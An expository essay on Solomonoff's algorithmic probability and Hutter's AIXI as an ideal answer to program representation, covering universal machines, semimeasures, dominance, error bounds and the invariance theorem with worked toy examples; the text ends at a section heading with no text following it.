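# AIXI and Algorithmic Probability as the Ideal Answer to Program Representation

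## The problem of representing programs

Program representation is the question of what language and form a learning system should use for knowledge it holds as computer programs. The choice normally determines what the system can learn. For example, a learner that can only represent straight lines will never find a curve, however much data it gets. Algorithmic probability and AIXI remove the choice by using every program at once. Algorithmic probability, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), predicts data by summing over all the programs that could have produced them, with more weight on shorter ones. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), uses a similar sum to choose actions. Both need unlimited computation, so nobody can run either as defined.

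The case for representing knowledge as programs is older than AIXI, but Moshe Looks and Ben Goertzel put it concisely in *Program Representation for General Intelligence* (2009). Most machine learning at the time worked on flat, uniform data such as lists of numbers. Programs can also capture relations and hierarchies. They are well specified, in that a program has only one meaning, unlike an English sentence, which may have several, and two differently written programs can be exactly equivalent. They are compact, because a short program can stand for a long stretch of regular data (a one-line loop prints a thousand 9s). They are combinatorial, meaning that one program can call another and copy, drop or rearrange its results. They are hierarchical, since a large program divides into subprograms.

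Because this definition requires compactness, Looks and Goertzel do not count disjunctive normal form as a program representation. Disjunctive normal form, a list of "and" clauses joined by "or", can express any true-or-false function of its inputs, but it makes too many functions long. For example, the function that is true when an odd number of 16 inputs are true needs 32,768 clauses, one for each combination of inputs that makes it true. If "and", "or" and "not" can be nested freely, a formula in which the inputs appear a total of 256 times is enough.

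Looks and Goertzel also draw on Eric Baum's theory that understanding a problem means having mental programs that solve it and many natural variations of it. They set aside recurrent neural networks, whose output feeds back into their input, as opaque and inefficient. They made this judgment before large neural networks took over most of the field, but the question of how to represent programs does not depend on it.

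Even if knowledge should take the form of programs, we still have to decide which programs. Two languages can express the same functions but differ in which functions have short programs, so a learner that tries short programs first will find different functions in each. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg states in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. The choice of language seems to be one such assumption.

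Looks and Goertzel nevertheless remark that the problem "dissolves in the limiting case of unbounded computational resources". They argue that algorithmic probability and AIXI are the solution because AIXI in effect simulates every program that agrees with what the agent has observed. They concede that AIXI is uncomputable, but add that a related agent, AIXItl, is computable and superior to any other agent bounded by time $t$ and space $l$. They hold that the choice of programming language is "of no consequence", since it only introduces a bias that disappears within a constant number of time steps. In a footnote, they extend this claim to the language in which AIXItl writes its proofs.

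Some of these claims are less precise than the work they draw on. In Hutter's account, $l$ is the length of an agent's program, not the memory it uses, and AIXItl itself needs computing time of order $t \cdot 2^l$. With programs of up to 100 bits, that is about $10^{30}$ times the time allowed to the agents it outperforms. Looks and Goertzel cite Solomonoff's 1964 paper for the claim that the universal distribution converges quickly, but Solomonoff warns in its abstract that it contains few rigorous results, and Hutter credits the convergence theorem to a paper Solomonoff published in 1978. Hutter writes that AIXI "(slightly)" depends on the choice of machine, while Sterkenburg reports that many people see this dependence as a main challenge to Solomonoff's theory.

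The remark also applies only when resources are unlimited. Looks and Goertzel consider representation "of paramount importance" when resources are finite, because programs have no size limit, different programs can do the same thing, and small changes to a program can affect its behavior erratically. They propose standard forms to make programs easier to work with.

### Machines and translators

Claims about "every program" presuppose a machine to run them. The standard choice is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each state and each symbol under the head, a fixed table specifies what to print, which way to move and which state comes next. Two rules are enough to print 010101…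 forever on a blank tape: in state 1, print 0, move right and go to state 2; in state 2, print 1, move right and go to state 1.

A Turing machine has an unlimited tape and no time limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Turing Machines* explains that these idealisations prevent a function from counting as uncomputable merely because memory or time would run out. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that anything a step-by-step procedure can compute, a Turing machine can compute too.

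Turing also showed how to write a machine's table as a number. For example, the table of his four-state machine for printing 010101… becomes a 47-digit number that begins 31332531. A universal machine reads such a description from its tape and then does what the described machine would do. Let $U$ be one fixed universal machine. A bit string means whatever $U$ does when it reads that string, so choosing $U$ amounts to choosing the programming language.

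There are infinitely many universal machines, and each can run the programs of all the others using a translator, a program that reads code written for one machine and carries it out on another. Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter call such translators interpreters in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). Suppose a translator from language A to language B takes 5,000 bits. A 1,000-bit program in A then becomes a 6,000-bit program in B, and a 1,000,000-bit program becomes one of 1,005,000 bits. The translator adds the same 5,000 bits to every program, which is the idea behind the invariance theorem and the main reason to think the language might not matter.

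### Programs that never stop

A program may run for ever. The program that prints 010101… keeps producing output, but others run for ever without printing anything, and an observer cannot always tell whether they are about to print something. For example, a program that tries all triples of positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ in turn and stops when it finds $a^3 + b^3 = c^3$ will never stop, because no such numbers exist. Establishing this takes a theorem of number theory, since watching the program run cannot rule out that it will stop later.

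The halting problem is to find a single procedure that decides, for every program, whether it eventually stops. No such procedure exists. If one did, a programmer could write a program $D$ that applies it to $D$'s own code, then loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "loops". Either answer would be false. Turing proved a closely related result, that no general process can determine from a machine's number whether the machine will print infinitely many digits or only finitely many. Anyone who wants to use all programs at once soon meets this obstacle, because there is no general way to exclude beforehand the programs that will stop producing output.

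### Weights that add up

A sum over all programs needs weights, and for the weights to act as probabilities, their total must not exceed 1. Let $\ell(p)$ be the number of bits in program $p$. A natural weight is $2^{-\ell(p)}$, the probability that $\ell(p)$ flips of a fair coin produce exactly $p$. But if every bit string counts as a program, the total is infinite, because the strings of each length contribute 1. For example, the two strings of length 1 have weight 1/2 each, and the four of length 2 have weight 1/4 each.

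The cure is to admit only a prefix-free set of programs, one in which no program is the beginning of another. The set 0, 10, 110, 111 qualifies, and its weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. The string 01 could not join it, because 0 is already a program. To see why the total can never exceed 1, imagine flipping a coin for ever. The resulting sequence can begin with at most one program from the set: if it began with two, the shorter would be the beginning of the longer. The events "the flips begin with $p$" therefore exclude one another, and their chances satisfy

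$$\sum_p 2^{-\ell(p)} \le 1.$$

This is Kraft's inequality. The total falls short of 1 when some sequences of flips never complete a program.

A machine can enforce the prefix-free property through the way it reads its input. *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (2012) does this with a prefix Turing machine, which reads its input tape in one direction only. The tape has no end marker, so the machine must determine from the bits themselves when the program is complete. If it halts after reading $p$, it never reads what follows, so no other program begins with $p$. The same scheme covers programs that print without ever halting if one counts, for a given piece of output, only the bits the machine has read by the time it appears.

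Programs can also include translators. A universal machine $U$ reads the code $\langle T\rangle$ of a machine $T$ and runs $T$ on the remaining bits. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* writes this as $U(\langle T\rangle\omega) = T(\omega)$ for every infinite stream of bits $\omega$. If $\langle T\rangle$ is 10 bits long, each program of $T$ becomes 10 bits longer on $U$, so its weight shrinks by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

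Because of the halting problem, a computer can approximate some sums of program weights without being able to determine their exact values. One example is the total weight of all programs that halt. A computer can run the programs side by side, starting one more in each round, and add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ whenever a program $p$ stops. The running total never falls and converges to the right value, but there is no general way to tell when the last significant addition has been made. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below in this way, with estimates that never fall. It is limit computable if a program can produce estimates that converge to it but may move both up and down on the way. Estimates of the ratio of two such totals can move both ways, since the ratio rises when only the numerator grows and falls when only the denominator grows. Sterkenburg points out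 that a later estimate of a limit-computable quantity may be no better than an earlier one.

### Prior, posterior and mixture

Both algorithmic probability and AIXI use the weights in Bayes' rule, the standard recipe for revising beliefs in the light of data. Each hypothesis $\nu$ starts with a prior weight $w_\nu$, the degree of belief in it before any data arrive, and assigns a probability $\nu(x)$ to each string of data $x$. The Bayesian mixture is the weighted sum

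$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x).$$

The data $x$ change the belief in $\nu$ from $w_\nu$ to the posterior weight $w_\nu\,\nu(x)/\xi(x)$. The mixture then assigns probability $\xi(xa)/\xi(x)$ to $a$ being the next symbol.

Suppose there are three hypotheses about a sequence of bits: it consists of 1s only (prior 1/2), it alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 (prior 1/4), or it comes from a fair coin (prior 1/4). The data 11 have probability 1 under the constant hypothesis, 0 under the alternating one and 1/4 under the coin, so their probability under the mixture is 1/2 + 0 + 1/16 = 9/16. The posterior weights are 8/9 for the constant sequence, 0 for the alternating one and 1/9 for the coin. The predicted chance of a third 1 is 8/9 + 1/18 = 17/18. If the third bit is 0 instead, the constant hypothesis is ruled out too, and the coin's posterior weight becomes 1.

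The calculation did not have to select a single hypothesis. Representation affects it through the prior, because a hypothesis with prior weight 0 keeps weight 0 whatever the data. Rathmanner and Hutter discuss this as the zero prior problem. A learner whose language cannot express the truth has in effect given it weight 0. They favour including every computable hypothesis. The weights then cannot all be equal, since infinitely many equal positive numbers have an infinite sum, so they have to taper off. Weights of the form $2^{-\ell(p)}$ do so, but the lengths still depend on $U$.

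### Actions and percepts

Unlike a predictor, which only observes, an agent also acts, and its actions affect what it observes next. Hutter describes the exchange between the agent and its environment, which is everything outside the agent, as a series of cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent sends an action $a_k$ to the environment, which returns a percept made up of an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the next action for every history of actions, observations and rewards. The environment's response may be random and may depend on the whole history, so the environment need not have a simple state that the agent can observe.

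In the simplest case, the agent and the environment are both Turing machines. Each machine's output tape is the other's input tape, and each has a private work tape that the other cannot read. The agent therefore learns about the environment only through percepts. Its task is to maximize its total reward over its horizon, the number of future cycles it takes into account.

A box with two buttons illustrates how the parts work together. In one possible environment, the left button always gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. In the other, the rewards are reversed. The agent gives each environment a prior weight of 1/2. Over a horizon of three cycles, a policy of always pressing left gets 3 in the first environment and 0 in the second, for an expected total of 1.5. Another policy presses left once and switches to right for good if no reward comes. It gets 3 in the first environment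 and 2 in the second, for an expected total of 2.5, because it uses the first percept to find out which environment it is in. With a horizon of one cycle, the agent has no chance to use that information, and both policies have an expected reward of 0.5.

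## Algorithmic probability: adding up all programs that fit the data

Algorithmic probability is the probability that a universal machine prints a given string when fair coin flips supply its program. Strings with short programs come up more often than strings without them, because fewer flips have to land the right way to produce a short program. To predict the next bit of a sequence, one compares the probabilities of its two possible continuations.

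### The definition

For a finite string $x$ and a universal machine $U$, the algorithmic probability of $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The asterisk means that the output begins with $x$ and may continue. The programs need not halt, and for prediction it is better if they do not, since a program that stops after printing $x$ generates no continuation of $x$.

$U$ is a monotone machine, which has a work tape for calculations but reads its input and writes its output in one direction only. More input can therefore extend the output but cannot change the bits already written.

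The sum covers only minimal programs. A program $p$ is minimal for $x$ if $U$ has read exactly $p$ when it prints the last bit of $x$. Without this condition, the sum would also count every extension of a minimal program. For example, if $U$ prints $x$ after reading 0, it also prints $x$ when the input is 00, 01 or 010, before reading the extra bits. The minimal programs for $x$ are prefix-free, so their weights add up to at most 1, and $M(x)$ is exactly the probability that the output begins with $x$.

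Given the data $x$, the predicted probability that the next bit is $b$ is

$$\frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}.$$

A program whose output conflicts with $x$ drops out of both sums. The others keep the weights they started with.

### A toy machine

A machine with four kinds of program illustrates the arithmetic. After reading 0, it prints 000… forever. After reading 10, it prints 0101…, and after 110 it prints 001001…. After reading 111, it copies every further input bit to its output. Printing 0 by copying takes one bit after 111, so the minimal copying program is 1110, with weight 1/16. For 00 it is 11100, with weight 1/32.

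| Program | Output | Part of M(0) | Part of M(00) | Part of M(000) | Part of M(001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000000… | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 010101… | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 001001… | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 111, then bits to copy | the copied bits | 0.0625 | 0.03125 | 0.015625 | 0.015625 |
| Total | | 0.9375 | 0.65625 | 0.515625 | 0.140625 |

After 00, the probability of a third 0 is 0.515625/0.65625, or about 0.786. Program 0 accounts for 76% of the weight. If the third bit is 1, program 0 no longer fits, and only 110 and the copying program fit the data 001. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/64, so their shares are 8/9 and 1/9. Program 110 prints a 0 next, while the copying program prints the next flip, which is 0 half the time, so the probability that the fourth bit is 0 is 8/9 + 1/18, or about 0.944.

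The copying program behaves like a fair coin because its input is random, even though the machine is deterministic. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) distinguishes such "samplers", which keep reading random bits after their code ends, from deterministic programs. Both kinds contribute to $M$, so the sum covers random processes as well as fixed patterns.

The toy machine has only three fixed patterns and a copier, so it is not universal. It has no program that prints 1s forever. After a hundred 1s, only the copier fits the data, so the predicted probability of another 1 is still 1/2. A universal machine has a program for every computable pattern, including a short one that prints 1s forever.

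Different programs with the same behavior cause no problem here, because their weights add. Suppose program 110 also printed 0101…. The alternating sequence would then have two programs, with weights 1/4 and 1/8, and every prediction would be the same as if it had one program of weight 3/8. The calculation does not have to determine whether the two programs are equivalent, which no general procedure can do. Padding does not change the total weight either. If a program reads and ignores ten extra bits before it prints anything, it splits into 1,024 minimal programs, each with 1/1,024 of the original weight. Such redundancy is a problem only for a search that tries programs one at a time.

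### Short programs and Kolmogorov complexity

On the toy machine, a single program contributes 97% of $M(000)$, which raises the question of how closely the shortest program alone can approximate the whole sum. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ measures the complexity of a string $x$ by the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print it. A string of a million 0s has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs with at most $n-11$ bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 of the $n$-bit strings has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

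Strictly, $K(x)$ refers to programs that print $x$ and halt. For monotone machines the corresponding quantity is $Km(x)$, the length of the shortest program whose output begins with $x$. That program alone contributes $2^{-Km(x)}$, so $M(x)$ cannot be smaller than this. It can be larger, but not by much. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, give the bounds

$$Km(x) - 2\log Km(x) \;\le\; -\log M(x) \;\le\; Km(x),$$

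which hold for universal machines, apart from constants. If the shortest program for $x$ has 1,000 bits, the left-hand side is about 980. All the longer programs together then raise the probability by a factor of about $2^{20}$ at most, which is a million, but small next to $2^{-1000}$. Gács and Vitányi conclude that predicting from the shortest explanation is not too different from predicting what most explanations agree on. It is not quite the same thing either, since on monotone machines no fixed constant bounds the gap.

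### Programs that stop printing

Suppose program 10 of the toy machine instead prints its first 0 and then loops forever. $M(0)$ is still 0.9375 and $M(00)$ is still 0.65625, but $M(01)$ falls from 0.28125 to 0.03125, because only the copier still prints 01. $M(00)$ and $M(01)$ now add up to 0.6875, which is 0.25 less than $M(0)$. This difference is the probability that the output is 0 and nothing more. After a first 0, the probability of another 0 is 0.7, the probability of a 1 is 0.033, and the probability of no next bit is 0.267.

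A semimeasure is a probability assignment that allows for such losses. It gives the empty string a value of at most 1, and it satisfies

$$\nu(x) \ge \nu(x0) + \nu(x1)$$

for every string $x$. If both hold with equality throughout, $\nu$ is an ordinary probability measure.

*(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) shows that a universal machine loses some probability after every string. Suppose a program prints a string $x$ of $n$ bits, whether or not it then prints more. We can add an instruction in front that runs the program until it has printed $n$ bits and then stops. The instruction has a fixed length, and specifying $n$ takes another $K(n)$ bits. So every program that prints $x$ has a slightly longer counterpart that prints only $x$, and the share of $M(x)$ lost is at least $c\,2^{-K(n)}$ for some constant $c > 0$. This guaranteed loss is larger after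 a million bits than after most nearby lengths because a million has a short description.

### The same probabilities as a mixture

A Bayesian mixture can also give the toy machine's probabilities. Let the hypotheses be "all 0s", "alternating", "period three" and "fair coin", with prior weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The mixture probability of 00 is 1/2 + 0 + 1/8 + (1/8)(1/4) = 0.65625, as before. For a universal machine, the mixture $\xi$ runs over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, each with a positive weight.

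This class is the right one because every monotone machine fed with coin flips produces a semimeasure in it, and every semimeasure in it comes from at least one such machine.

A program can list all monotone machines by writing down one table after another, but no program can list exactly the machines whose output never stops. This is one reason to use semimeasures instead of ordinary computable measures, which might seem more natural. Sterkenburg describes the move to semimeasures as a way around a diagonal argument, which shows that any measure that gives enough weight to every computable measure is itself uncomputable, and so falls outside the class it was meant to cover. Some lower semicomputable semimeasures, by contrast, do cover their whole class. In Sterkenburg's view, semimeasures are used mainly because this construction needs them, and it is hard to say what the missing probability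 represents.

Wood and colleagues proved that the sum over programs and the mixture define the same set of probability assignments, if we ignore the empty string. One direction follows from grouping the programs of $U$ by the machine $T_i$ whose code they begin with. If the code has $c_i$ bits, the programs in that group together contribute $2^{-c_i}\nu_i(x)$, where $\nu_i$ is the semimeasure that $T_i$ produces from coin flips. Adding these contributions over all $i$ gives a mixture with weights $2^{-c_i}$.

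The converse construction starts with the weights and builds a machine. For a weight of 3/8, for example, it assigns one two-bit code and one three-bit code, both of which start the same $T_i$. If the weights are only lower semicomputable, the construction assigns a new code each time the estimate of a weight rises. It never runs out of codes because the weights add up to at most 1. *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (Sterkenburg, 2015) points out a gap in this part of the proof. The list of machines may cover every semimeasure and still leave out some machines, in which case the new machine is not universal. Sterkenburg fixes this by showing that one can always insert a universal machine into the list at a place where it changes none of the probabilities.

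So choosing a programming language is the same as choosing prior weights. Sterkenburg adds that if we fix a single standard list of hypotheses in advance, every version of $M$ corresponds to some computable set of weights on that list that sum to exactly 1.

The weights are not unique, because the list of hypotheses includes mixtures of other hypotheses. The weight of a mixture can always be divided among its components without changing any prediction. This undercuts Hutter's argument for weights of the form $2^{-K(i)}$. He argues that they are the best because no other computable or lower semicomputable weights exceed them by more than a constant factor. Sterkenburg shows that every version of $M$ can be rewritten with weights that have this property, and calls the supposed optimality meaningless.

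### Dominance

It follows from the mixture that, for every lower semicomputable semimeasure $\nu$, there is a constant $c_\nu > 0$ with

$$M(x) \ge c_\nu\,\nu(x) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

This property is called dominance. The constant is the weight of $\nu$ in the mixture, and the inequality holds because the other terms of the sum cannot be negative. For example, if it takes 200 bits to describe the toy machine to $U$, then $M$ gives every string at least $2^{-200}$ times the probability that the toy machine gives it. This factor is tiny, but it does not depend on the string's length. Hutter's *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (2005) states the constant as $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest description of $\nu$.

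Statisticians often use an integral to average over a continuous range of hypotheses, such as all possible biases of a coin. Although $M$ is a sum over separate programs, it also dominates these averages when the model meets certain computability and smoothness conditions. Troiani and Murfet show this by constructing, for any such model, a single monotone machine that approximates the average. The machine uses some of its random input to pick a region of the parameter space and some to generate data from the centre of that region, and it narrows the region as the output grows. Its probabilities stay within a factor of about 5.2 of the exact integral, no matter how much data there is.

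The proof that $M$'s predictions approach the true probabilities requires only dominance, but dominance does not uniquely determine $M$. Wood and colleagues take a semimeasure that dominates all the others and change its first step so that 0 and 1 each have probability exactly 1/2, with no probability lost. The result still dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, but no universal machine produces it, because a universal machine loses some probability at every step. Wood and colleagues leave open whether being produced by a universal machine has any benefit for prediction.

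### From Solomonoff to Levin

The idea of predicting with programs came up at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence. As Gács and Vitányi tell it, John McCarthy, one of the organisers, suggested that every mathematical problem amounts to finding an input that makes a given machine print a given output. Solomonoff objected that predicting the continuation of a sequence does not have this form. McCarthy replied that if a machine printed the sequence so far and then kept going, what it printed next would surely be a reasonable extrapolation. They did not develop the idea further at the time.

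In a report of November 1960, Solomonoff proposed giving a sequence the probability $2^{-n}$ if its shortest binary description has $n$ digits. This proposal had two technical problems. First, the weights of all binary strings have an infinite sum, so Solomonoff added a factor $(1-\varepsilon)^k$ for strings of length $k$. Second, a rule based only on the shortest description can produce only powers of two as probabilities. In the 1964 paper, Solomonoff proposed four models and thought it likely, but not certain, that the first was equivalent to the other three. He handled the infinite sum better there, using a forerunner of monotone machines, but kept some of the report's makeshift formulas. According to Sterkenburg, one of the four models was already a mixture over all computable measures.

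Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, made the theory rigorous in 1970 and 1971 with monotone machines, semimeasures and the dominance theorem. Monotone machines remove both of the 1960 problems. Gács and Vitányi say that Levin arrived at $M$ as a natural tool for studying randomness and was not trying to repair Solomonoff's work. Kolmogorov had reached the idea of complexity independently, in 1963–64 by his own account, and Gregory Chaitin was a third inventor. For Solomonoff, complexity was a by-product of the search for a prior, and few people seem to have noticed his papers until Kolmogorov began to cite them in 1968.

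Solomonoff welcomed Levin's version except for the missing probability, and always preferred to normalize by rescaling the predictions to add up to 1. On the toy machine with the looping program, this turns 0.7 and 0.033 into 0.955 and 0.045. The mathematician Robert Solovay proved in about 1992 that any way of turning $M$ into a measure changes the relative probabilities of some continuations by more than any constant factor. Solomonoff later showed that the expected effect of such changes quickly goes to zero if the data come from a computable measure. Normalization preserves dominance because the rescaled values are never smaller than the original ones. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, therefore note that the normalized version predicts just as well. However, the normalized version is not lower semicomputable.

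### Does the preference for simplicity matter?

Many accounts present algorithmic probability as a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. Solomonoff made the connection in 1964, taking the simplest hypothesis to be the one with the shortest description. Hutter credits him with combining Occam's razor, probability theory and Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that fits the observations.

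A LessWrong post, *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, goes further and tries to derive Occam's razor. It assumes only that some program computes our world and that, since we do not know which, we should treat the program's bits as coin flips. Worlds with short programs are then more probable, without a separate assumption favoring simplicity. The post's notion of simplicity covers more than program length, because a hypothesis can also gain weight from having many programs. This might happen if the same physics can be written in many coordinate systems.

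Sterkenburg showed in 2015 that fair coin flips are not needed to define algorithmic probability. Universal machines can read bits from any computable source that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, and the resulting set of probability assignments is the same, provided the machines don't use codes that the source never produces. If a coin lands on 1 nine times out of ten, for example, the four-bit program 1111 has probability 0.656 and the one-bit program 0 has probability 0.1, so a longer program can outweigh a shorter one. Yet for every $M$ that comes from a fair coin, another universal machine produces exactly the same $M$ from the biased coin. The result also weakens a second traditional justification, the principle of indifference, which recommends equal probabilities for programs of equal length.

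In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg argues from this that the predictor is good because it learns any computable pattern, not because it favors simplicity. The proof that it learns these patterns uses dominance, which does not depend on how $M$ is written. Brevity appears in only one of the ways of writing $M$.

I would not read this as showing that $M$ is indifferent to simplicity.

When a fixed machine runs programs generated by fair coin flips, strings with short programs get more probability. Some preference of this kind is unavoidable because the weights of infinitely many hypotheses must approach zero, but this is true of any prior over an infinite list, whichever hypotheses come first. Sterkenburg similarly argues that every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so favours what is simple by that measure. The derivation in the LessWrong post has the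 same problem, since random programs favour whatever is short in the language that runs them. The post acknowledges that the theory is quite sensitive to the choice of machine.

The argument from dominance therefore supports including every computable hypothesis, but doesn't settle which ones should count as simple. The weights still affect how quickly the predictor learns. A hypothesis with weight 1/8 needs far less evidence to prevail than one with weight $2^{-1000}$, even though dominance holds for both.

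## How fast the predictor learns and what the choice of language costs

If a computable source generates the data, the universal predictor's total error stays below a finite limit, however many predictions it makes. The limit is proportional to the length of the shortest program for the source. Switching to another programming language changes that length by at most the length of a translator, so the limit is finite in every language. However, a translator can be much longer than the programs it translates. The limit also doesn't determine when the errors occur.

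### From dominance to a limit on error

Suppose the data are one fixed sequence, such as the binary digits of π, and the shortest program that prints it has $k$ bits. Write $x_{1:n}$ for the first $n$ bits and $x_{<t}$ for the bits before $x_t$. The program contributes $2^{-k}$ to $M(x_{1:n})$ for every $n$. Multiplying the probabilities that the predictor gives to the successive bits therefore yields

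$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} M(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;\ge\; M(x_{1:n}) \;\ge\; 2^{-k}.$$

Suppose someone always bets on the more probable bit. Whenever the bet is wrong, the true bit had a probability of at most 1/2, so multiplying by that probability at least halves the product. The product never falls below $2^{-k}$, so it can halve at most $k$ times, and there are at most $k$ wrong bets.

Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives this argument for any Bayesian mixture, with $\log_2(1/w)$ in place of $k$, where $w$ is the weight of the true hypothesis. For finite classes with equal weights, the limit cannot be improved. One example is a class of eight sequences, one for each choice of the first three bits, all followed by zeros. Any guessing rule gets all three bits wrong on one of these sequences, which matches the limit of $\log_2 8 = 3$ errors.

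Taking logarithms of the product gives a limit on the errors in the probabilities themselves. The sum of $-\ln M(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is at most $k \ln 2$. For any $a$ between 0 and 1, $(1-a)^2$ is at most $-\tfrac12 \ln a$, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \bigl(1 - M(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2 \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,k \;\approx\; 0.35\,k.$$

An infinite sum of positive terms is finite only if the terms approach zero, so the probability of the true next bit approaches 1. The unsquared errors also have a finite sum, which is at most $k \ln 2$, or about $0.69k$, because $1-a$ is at most $-\ln a$.

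For example, the toy machine with four kinds of program gives the first five bits of 00000… probabilities of about 0.94, 0.70, 0.79, 0.985 and 0.992. Because it has a one-bit program for this sequence, the product of all the probabilities can't fall below 1/2. The squared errors add up to about 0.14, below the limit of 0.35 for a one-bit program.

### Random sources

If the source is random, even someone who knows the true distribution $\mu$ cannot foresee every bit. The error to measure is then the difference between the predicted probability and the true one. Dominance gives $M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$, apart from a constant factor, and so

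$$\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{M(x_{1:n})} \;\le\; K(\mu)\ln 2,$$

apart from an added constant. Both probabilities on the left are products over the successive bits, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per bit. The expected value of each term under $\mu$ is the relative entropy for that step. It measures how much worse the predictor expects to do, in logarithmic terms, than someone who knows $\mu$. By Pinsker's inequality, the relative entropy is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities of a 0. Adding up the steps gives the theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978:

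$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\bigl(M(0 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(0 \mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2 \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu),$$

again apart from a constant. The expectation $\mathbf{E}$ averages over the sequences that $\mu$ might produce. With $\mu$-probability 1, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones.

For example, suppose a coin lands on 1 with probability 3/4 and a 100-bit program describes it. The predictor's expected total squared error is then at most about 35, even if we flip the coin forever.

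The theorem assumes that $\mu$ is computable. Sterkenburg considers this a real assumption about the world and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who said that nature is not, as far as he knew, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". There are two ways to weaken the assumption. The first allows $\mu$ to be missing from the mixture. Hutter shows that if the relative entropy between $\mu$ and some hypothesis in the mixture never exceeds $c$, the bound on the total relative entropy rises by only $c$. The second assumes no true distribution. The inequality between $M(x)$ and $\nu(x)$ holds for every string and every computable $\nu$, wherever the string came from, so on any sequence the predictor's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of a given computable predictor by at most a constant. This doesn't imply that the universal predictor does well on a sequence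 where every computable predictor does badly.

### Using predictions to make decisions

People usually make predictions in order to act on them. In Hutter's example, someone decides each morning between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella has a loss of 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one. Sunglasses have a loss of 0 in the sun and 1 in the rain. If the probability of rain is $p$, the expected loss is $0.1 + 0.2p$ for the umbrella and $p$ for the sunglasses, so the umbrella is better whenever $p$ exceeds 1/8. A small error in the forecast matters only if it pushes $p$ across this threshold.

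Let $L_n^{\mu}$ be the expected total loss over $n$ days of someone who knows $\mu$ and chooses the best action each time. Let $L_n^{M}$ be the loss of someone who uses $M$ instead. If every single loss lies between 0 and 1, then

$$0 \;\le\; L_n^{M} - L_n^{\mu} \;\le\; 2\ln 2\,K(\mu) + 2\sqrt{L_n^{\mu}\,\ln 2\,K(\mu)}.$$

For a 100-bit source, the first term is about 139. If the informed person loses nothing, the other can expect to lose at most about 139. If the informed person loses 10,000 in total, the other loses at most about 1,800 more, or 18%. At a total of 1,000,000, the extra loss is at most about 16,800, or 1.7%. The extra loss can keep growing with the informed person's total, but the ratio between the two totals approaches 1.

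Hutter also shows that the corresponding limit on the number of wrong predictions cannot be improved in general, because for some classes of hypotheses every predictor makes essentially at least that many errors. On this basis, Hutter considers sequence prediction solved in a universal way, computational issues aside. This conclusion applies when actions don't affect the data, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather.

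### The invariance theorem

All these limits contain $K(\mu)$, which depends on the universal machine. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. Let $U$ and $V$ be universal machines. Then there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \;\le\; c.$$

To prove it, let $q$ be the shortest program that makes $V$ print $x$, and let $s$ be a translator that makes $U$ behave like $V$. If $U$ reads $s$ followed by $q$, it prints $x$. So $K_U(x)$ is at most $K_V(x) + \ell(s)$, where $\ell(s)$ is the same for every $x$. A translator in the other direction gives the same inequality with the machines swapped, and $c$ is the length of the longer translator. The same argument applies to descriptions of distributions and also gives $M_U(x) \ge 2^{-\ell(s)} M_V(x)$.

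Suppose the translator from $V$ to $U$ is 1,000 bits long. The table gives the limits on total squared error for sources of three sizes, if $U$ has no shorter way to describe these sources.

| Shortest program on V (bits) | Limit with V | Shortest program on U (bits) | Limit with U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 1,100 | 381 |
| 10,000 | 3,466 | 11,000 | 3,812 |
| 1,000,000 | 346,574 | 1,001,000 | 346,920 |

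The translator adds about 347 to the limit in each row. This raises the limit by 0.1% for the largest source but multiplies it by 11 for the smallest. The choice of language therefore matters most for sources that are simple in one of the languages, which are also the sources people hope to learn quickly.

### Does the bias disappear after a constant number of steps?

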